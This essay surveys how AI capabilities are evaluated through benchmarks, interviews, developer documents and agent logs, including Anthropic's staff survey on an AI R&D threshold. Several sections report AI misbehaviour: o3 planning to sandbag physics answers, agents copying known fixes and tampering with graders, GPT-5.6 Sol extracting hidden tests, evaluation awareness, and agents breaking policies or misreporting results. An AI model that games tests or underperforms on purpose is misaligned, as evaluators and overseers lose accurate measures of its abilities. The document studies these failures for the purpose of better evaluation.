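# Learning what an AI system can do from interviews, internal documents and logs

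## What does it mean to learn what an AI system can do without a fixed test?

AI evaluation is the study of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Most of the field relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Every system gets the same tasks, so evaluators can rank one system against another. Evaluators can also question the people who build or use a system, read what its developer has written about it, and go through the records that computers keep while it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives the main reason to use these other sources, which is that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the real world.

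Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI model could do the work of a junior machine learning researcher. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced that it had met the goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that this was by OpenAI's own metrics.

A benchmark would answer part of the question. RE-Bench, for example, uses seven automatically scored research-engineering problems to compare AI systems with human experts under time limits. A high score is good evidence that a model can write and tune machine-learning code towards a known target. But a junior researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that tasks with a fixed metric leave out this part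 of the job.

Interviews can reveal some of what an AI system can do. Someone who delegates work to a model every day can say which tasks she hands over and which she keeps, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked its own staff these questions. Small changes in how people work can also be informative. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff there report that AI coding tools are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. A benchmark would be very unlikely to pick up this change.

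The detail comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the public post that announced the company's research intern, which draws on internal usage data. It defines a "research intern" as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which gives some idea of how much direction the system receives.

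A log is any machine-made record of what a system received, did or produced. Kirgis and colleagues had very full logs from their study of agents, which are AI models that take actions in a loop, using tools, towards a goal. (The prompts, tools and control code that make a model an agent are its scaffold.) They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to produce a publishable paper, and gave it six days, $3,000 of model usage, separate credits for graphics processors and open access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

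The logs were more useful than the grades, which alone would suggest that the model cannot do research. The logs show that the agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, but they lacked judgement. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats.

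These results don't contradict OpenAI, which claimed success on well-defined tasks under human direction. The two NeurIPS questions were open-ended, and the agents worked on them almost alone. Whether a model can do a junior researcher's job depends a good deal on how well defined the work is and how much direction the researcher gets.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account from Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Nobody can directly observe whether a language model is trying, so in practice evaluators rely on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, time and computing power they use to draw out a system's best performance. According to *Frontier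 Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. The paper cites 2024 work by METR, an evaluation organisation, in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than a newer model version did.

Capabilities also come in degrees. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present, and proposes tying each claim to a domain, the set of inputs on which the model succeeds. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers reliably but make mistakes with twenty-digit ones, so the claim that it "can add" would be true only for the shorter numbers.

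Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody has asked for that behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity works differently, because too much of it can hurt as well as too little. So they replace the single difficulty b with a band running from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

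P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the slope steeper when the band is narrow. Suppose a system prefers red but must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, it can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers used propensities estimated on one benchmark to predict behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions from propensity and capability together were better than predictions from either alone.

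Fixed tests can measure propensities once someone has decided which one to look for, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits. Outside such tests, propensities are easy to confuse with capabilities. Both research agents stopped after spending less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest, and one declared itself done seven hours before its deadline. They may have been unable to do more, or merely disposed to stop. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. They also mention another benchmark whose operators had to prompt an OpenAI model to continue each time it stopped early. Stopping early looks more like a propensity than a limit on capability, but the logs are not enough to be sure.

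### Why success and failure count differently

If a system completes a task, it can do so under the conditions of that run, but a failure is weaker evidence about what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a system's abilities, but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because a better prompt or scaffold might turn them into successes. They cite the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model a new scaffold, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

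The rule about successes also needs care, because systems sometimes pass a test in a way its designers didn't intend. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found the answers to security exercises in online blogs or altered the code that scored them. An agent may also solve a task as intended but only rarely, so some evaluators report the share of tasks that it solves on all five of five attempts, a much stricter standard than solving them once.

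Failures have many causes besides inability. A tool may be missing, the task may be flawed, or the model may refuse or fail on purpose. The same paper cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its chain of thought (the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts) that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. A score based on outcomes alone would have shown that the answers were wrong, but not why.

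The experiment that produced the two rejected research papers is decent evidence about two models in mid-2026 on two questions, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what AI systems can do. Kirgis and colleagues made trial runs, raised the reasoning effort and extended the deadline by a day. They also repeated one of the two projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all of the same failings. However, a bug forced 14 restarts in one of the main runs and five in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's working context. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. The team plans to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models.

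### Testimony, documents and traces

Evidence from outside a fixed test comes as testimony (what people say), documents (what an organisation wrote down) and traces (what machines recorded). It helps to ask who made each piece of evidence and why, because different purposes tend to lead to different kinds of error.

When people give testimony, they answer someone's questions from memory and from what they already believe. Before running the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict the outcome. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, and the agents got past every technical obstacle but one. These forecasts are little evidence of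 how well people report what they have seen, but they show that informed people can be right about a model's judgement and wrong about its engineering, and that a reader can't tell which from their answers alone. People's interests can also affect their testimony. The graders of the two AI-written papers knew that an AI had written them, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the team that ran the study had publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they disclosed this as a bias.

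An organisation writes a document for an audience, such as customers, regulators, the public or its own management, and the likely error lies in what it chooses to include. OpenAI set the research-intern goal, defined the term, chose the measurements and announced the result, and it could have chosen differently at each step. Omissions can matter as much as the contents. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the 81-page system card, the developer's published report on the testing of the model, doesn't mention this. Statements that run against the author's interest, such as the figure on human interventions, deserve more weight. Readers can also read claims into a document that its author didn't make. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays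 for every human workday; eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Machines produce logs automatically for debugging, billing or scoring, not to impress a reader. The most useful kind for evaluators is the transcript, which records one conversation or agent run in order. A complete transcript contains the agent's starting instructions and tools, each step (the model's reasoning, its action, and the reply or error message that came back), and the final submission and its grading. The typical error in a log is an omission. If the log leaves out part of the instructions, a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it. Logs also contain text written by the AI system, which can be false. In five instances in the research experiment, a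 helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught each one. People also have to interpret the logs. Members of the research team had the full record but disagreed about whether their agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgement or become locked into an early belief.

In practice, a single source can combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's post is a document, its story about office hours is testimony, and its success rates come from traces that an AI classifier labelled. To judge how far to trust a claim in the post, a reader has to trace it to its original source.

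### Discovering a capability and checking a claim

Evaluators can use any of this material to find a capability that nobody had tested for, or to check an existing claim. Benchmarks are weak at finding capabilities nobody has thought of, because their designers have to decide what to test. Barnett and Thiergart count this among the basic limits of AI evaluation, since evaluators may never look for the ability that turns out to matter. Users can come across such abilities without looking for them, and logs can record them. During one of the research runs, four rented computing units kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the fault. No one had set that as a task, but a reader of the log can see that the agent did it.

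One well-documented case can be enough for discovery, and the main danger is overlooking it. Kirgis and colleagues, in their paper on log analysis, give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Because the event is rare, evaluators can confirm every suspected case by hand, so they should design the search to miss as few as possible. Checking a general claim, such as that some behaviour makes success more likely, is more demanding because false alarms distort the answer as much as misses do. The evaluator needs a labelling method with a known error rate, tested on transcripts that were not used to develop it.

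An AI-written paper that gets through peer review shows that a system can produce one such paper, but it is little evidence of how often the system can do so, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI entered three papers by its AI Scientist system for a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the other two matter just as much for judging the system's reliability.

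The same applies to the research intern. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks for which its classifier could find a clear outcome. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many tasks that leaves out, and to read transcripts of the successes to see whether people made small corrections or did the difficult part of the work.

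## What do fixed benchmarks miss or get wrong?

A benchmark's designers choose all its tasks in advance, so none are left out of the count, as some are in OpenAI's figures for its research intern. But the score only records how a system did on those tasks. Anyone who uses it to decide whether the system can do a job has to assume that the score reflects a real ability and that the ability will carry over to the job.

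In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues sort the ways these assumptions fail into problems of internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether a score reflects the ability the designers wanted to measure, and external validity is whether the result carries over to real use. They treat safety separately because an agent can reach the right result and still cause damage along the way. They built this taxonomy by reading hundreds of agent logs, then compared it with published reports from METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators.

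Whether a problem with a test concerns internal or external validity depends on the test's purpose. Suppose an agent reaches its token limit partway through a hacking exercise. If the test is meant to measure how well the agent can hack, the limit makes the score inaccurate, which is a problem of internal validity. If the test is meant to measure what the agent can do within that limit, the score is accurate, but real attackers may be able to use more tokens, which is a problem of external validity.

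### Scores that are too high

Many of the documented errors come from SWE-bench and its successors, which test whether an agent can repair software. Each task starts from a problem that programmers once reported and fixed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. Since people solved these problems long ago, the answers are often online.

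Jain, of the AI coding tool company Cursor, measured how often agents look up the answers to benchmark problems in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would lower the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor removed the projects' version histories and blocked most internet access, the score fell only to 73.0%, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve many of the problems whose answers it had looked up.

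*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also reports that one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked the site, the model still passed 237 of them.

Lookup also exaggerates progress, because newer models do more of it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat the older Opus 4.6 by about 15 points under the usual conditions but by only about 6 under Cursor's strict ones. OpenAI's models generally lost fewer points than Opus 4.8 under the strict conditions. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, a result the company had no commercial reason to publicise.

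Agents can also interfere with the scoring. The original SWE-bench Pro setup graded each solution in the same computing environment the agent had just used. To show the danger, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that fixed nothing but got full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some real agents without internet access altered stored copies of outside software that the project relied on, and these changes did not appear in the code they submitted.

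Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if conditions changed slightly. Finding an existing fix may be good programming, but an agent that relies on doing so could fail on a new bug, which has no published fix. Cursor's rerun gives a rough idea of how much of the score depended on published fixes being available.

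### Scores that are too low

A capable agent can fail because something is missing from its environment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In many agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks.

Graders can be too strict as well. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an overly narrow tolerance for numerical answers led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. The AI Security Institute found that its scoring had counted refusals as failures when models abruptly ended a cybersecurity exercise or stopped engaging with it. Instructions can also make models look less capable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes a web-research benchmark where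 agents are instructed not to guess, which led some models to withhold correct answers they had already found.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such faults from SWE-bench by paying engineers to review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In over a third of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

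The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, and comes to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If those were all impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. So the benchmark marked down correct solutions and raised the scores of models that had seen the answers in training.

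OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but soon withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Leading models still reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct work. Some faults make tasks easier: for 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers named most often was a test that checks too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

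### From capability to real use

An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor guide to how useful a system will be. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Many of the maintainers' objections concerned readability and project standards, which the tests don't check.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a related limit of METR's own tests. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, so they resemble work for a new hire or freelancer more than work for someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Results also vary by subject. In a separate post, METR (2026) estimated that models could handle tasks of similar length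 in mathematics and software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by sight.

Benchmarks can also understate real-world performance, because many allow an agent fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than a determined attacker could pay for. In one study of cyberattacks that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents kept improving as their token limit rose to 50 million.

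Pass-or-fail scoring also hides harm. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both score zero. Successful runs can have problems too. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written policy, nearly 40% of the successful runs broke the policy. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents use the wrong credit card to book flights.

### Saturation and METR's time horizon

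A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. METR's task suite has been approaching saturation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and reports a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can work alone.

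METR can place the crossing point accurately only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, and it is running short of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Since May it has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The shortage also makes small choices by the analysts matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

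In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how it treats these runs.

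| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-bench Pro, so counting every attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them all as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would be most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

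Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with the existing model Claude Opus 4.6. The largest figure is more than twenty times higher. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

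### How the harness changes a score

Even without cheating or faulty tasks, a score depends on the software that connects the model to the test, which evaluators often call the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, scores models on how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, in results published on the same day in September 2026.

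ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the setting is the same. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the adapter.

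OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely cause in July. It reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

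ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's models face the same minimal conditions, while the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

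### When a model recognises a test

Public benchmarks make it fairly easy for a model to recognize that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. Kapoor and colleagues found web agents that looked up their own benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied the answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had found a benchmark for AI systems.

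The clues can be subtler. In a case Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a reported bug using the copy of the program installed in its test environment. The evaluators had built that environment after the bug was fixed, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Here awareness led the agent to a shortcut that could inflate its score, whereas o3's plan to fail physics questions would have lowered its score. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting scores in only one direction.

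METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but didn't say how often it saw either. It is more worried about tests of propensity, because a model that knows it is being tested can behave well there and differently elsewhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models show much less misbehavior, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't determine which, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

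### What benchmarks do well

Despite these faults, benchmarks allow comparisons that scattered observations don't. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, on one shared system, for about $40,000. In most of their comparisons, more reasoning effort made the agents less accurate. A user could hardly have established that from a few bad answers at the higher setting. METR likewise says that its comparisons between two models are less uncertain than its estimates of one model's horizon, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

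A benchmark result also includes the number of attempts, which a single success such as Sakana's accepted workshop paper does not. Because the tasks stay fixed, other people can repeat the test and look for mistakes. OpenAI, Cursor, and Dan and colleagues could all examine the same 731 tasks.

### Would better benchmarks solve the problem?

If faulty tasks and leaked answers cause most of the trouble, the obvious remedy is better tests, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a serious attempt to build one. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind the original, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the set, but that doesn't mean 66% of tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense, because for 223 of them the only specific change was to the grading files. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. When they rewrote a task description,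 a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The researchers also cut off agents' internet access and graded every solution in a clean environment.

The resulting test is much cleaner but already close to saturation. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). The benchmark still separates weaker systems, and scores on a subset of 51 harder tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even there the best model failed only one task.

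Other developers have also become more careful. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, says that agents could look up answers in some form on all four agent benchmarks it used, and describes how the company closed one of the leaks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses graders designed to treat an agent's code as potentially hostile. Its developers altered the values in public tests so that memorised answers would fail, and attacked their own graders during development.

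Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built benchmark would avoid errors of internal validity, but they doubt that anyone can build one for long, open-ended tasks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The repair of SWE-bench Pro supports their doubt. Dan and colleagues found many of the benchmark's faults by having an AI judge read transcripts of failed runs, and they still audit transcripts because grading in a clean environment can't catch every forgery.

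Cleaner grading also does little to make benchmark results a better guide to real work. A project's maintainers may still reject code that passes a perfect set of tests, and some of the repairs, such as blocking web search or access to a project's history, make the test less realistic. Programmers use both all the time, and Jain notes that some evaluations should allow them because using the available information well is part of the skill. Blocking them gives a better measure of unaided problem-solving but less evidence of how the agent would work with its usual tools.

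## What can the people who work with a model say about its abilities?

A programmer who uses an AI model every day sees how it works with its usual tools. She may also give it jobs that last for weeks, or jobs where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. She can therefore learn things about the model that a benchmark doesn't measure. Since late 2025, Anthropic has relied partly on what its staff say when deciding whether a new model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

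At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. A model would cross one of these, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Any model near this threshold should easily pass a set of automated tests, so a model that failed them was clearly below it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model had roughly reached the limits of these tests, so the company also asked 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, and Anthropic based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

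Anthropic asks staff because it thinks measuring a model's effect on real research inside the company may be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that the company could no longer rely on its tests and had released the model based on an employee survey, but still thought the release was justified and that other developers' systems were worse. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. It chose to write one anyway because it could not tell how far the model was from the threshold, so the survey result mattered less than it might have.

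### Whom to ask, and about what

The 18 people who judged Opus 4.5 were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For Opus 4.6, the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It explains in a footnote that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so their answers can exaggerate what a model could do across the company, but that people who have hardly used a model can't have an informed opinion of it.

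The change in respondents seems to have affected the results. Staff gave lower estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity than heavy users had given in earlier surveys, even though it was the newer model. Anyone comparing surveys from different months therefore has to check whether the model changed or only the respondents did. It would help to record each person's role and hours of use and to report heavy and light users separately, though with 16 people the groups would be tiny.

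How long people have used the model also matters. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends that Anthropic publish how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had. For example, Anthropic opened an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published survey results in the system card on 7 April, so most respondents had used it for six weeks at most. That is too short to watch a model handle many week-long projects, so their opinions about such projects must have come partly from seeing it do shorter ones.

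A good interviewer asks about recent events before asking for an overall judgment. She might ask an engineer to describe the last three tasks he gave the model, including any he took back, and what he had to do himself. Asking for the last three is better than asking for examples, because people tend to remember the best and worst results. She would then ask whether the model could replace a junior colleague. By then she knows what experience his answer is based on and has details that someone can check against logs.

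In the Opus 4.6 survey, some of the staff who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher also thought it was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very small gains from using it. These answers are hard to reconcile. A few questions about particular tasks might have shown which answers came from the person's experience and which were guesses about a loosely defined job.

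Staff may also hesitate to tell an employer that the model it is about to release has crossed a dangerous threshold, because their colleagues built it and some staff own shares in the company. Anonymous forms reduce this pressure, but then nobody can ask a respondent to explain a puzzling answer. An outside organisation could hold the names and ask follow-up questions without telling the employer who gave which answer.

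### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The main question was whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic. Of the 16 respondents, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then asked those last five to clarify their views, and reports that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the original split, but its headline result is that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

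Anthropic used the same result in its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the periodic reports in which it argues publicly about the dangers of its models. METR reviewed the part about automated research. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which Anthropic had published.

METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR published two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct this.

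Even 15 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 15 thought the chance was zero or 40%. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but these answers alone are consistent with any chance below 50%. METR suggests adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

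The sample was also small. Suppose the 15 were a random sample from a large group of similar staff, of whom a fraction p would say yes. The chance that none of the 15 says yes is

(1 − p)¹⁵.

If a share p of such staff believe that the model could do the job, the chance that none of 15 say so is (1 − p)^15. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), which is about 0.18. So zero out of 15 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 18% of such staff believing that the model could do the job. To lower that limit to 1%, Anthropic would need to ask about 300 people and have all of them say no.

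The answers before the follow-up give a very different estimate of 31% (five of 16), with a 95% interval from about 11% to 59%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic interpreted five conversations. The calculation also favors the survey by assuming a random sample, whereas Anthropic chose the respondents to cover a range of roles.

The 18% is an upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes, while the 50% is an upper limit on the probability that each person who said no might still give it. Asking more people would lower only the 18%, and it would do little about shared errors, since colleagues who use the same tools and talk every day can all be wrong in the same way. METR treated the coarse answers as a bigger problem than the number of respondents, which seems right.

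The wording may have pushed people towards reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the safety level associated with the threshold), and respondents read in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table with a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening could make people somewhat more likely to rule the level out, and that the heading could anchor them to a low view of the model, though it didn't object to explaining the survey's purpose. A more neutral version could ask which parts of an L4's job the model will and won't be able to do in three months.

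In a later, smaller change of wording, the risk report left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to the scaffold. This made the result look slightly stronger than it was, since a person can doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still think a serious effort would be.

Anthropic had a fair reason to contact people whose answers contradicted each other, but it contacted only those whose answers implied a high risk. If any of the 11 who said "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody found out, so the procedure could correct only answers that overstated the risk. It may also be harder to defend an alarming answer to a colleague who messages you directly than to tick it on a form. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries to work from. Anthropic could instead have put the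 same follow-up questions to all 16, or to a few chosen at random.

METR also thought the survey set too high a bar. Suppose AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study. Anthropic's staff could truthfully say that the model couldn't replace a researcher, because it couldn't choose its own direction. But AI progress might still speed up enormously, and the dangers Anthropic describes could arise even if every respondent had answered "unlikely".

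### Why METR still agreed

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It says it would probably have disagreed given only the evidence in the original risk report. Its agreement depended on its own evaluations of the model and on the model's record in public use. METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, far short of weeks of unsupervised work. By late April, the public had been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

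Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. METR found that these made the risk look lower, but not low enough without the outside evidence. (Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review, and used it neither to stop the review nor to redact anything.)

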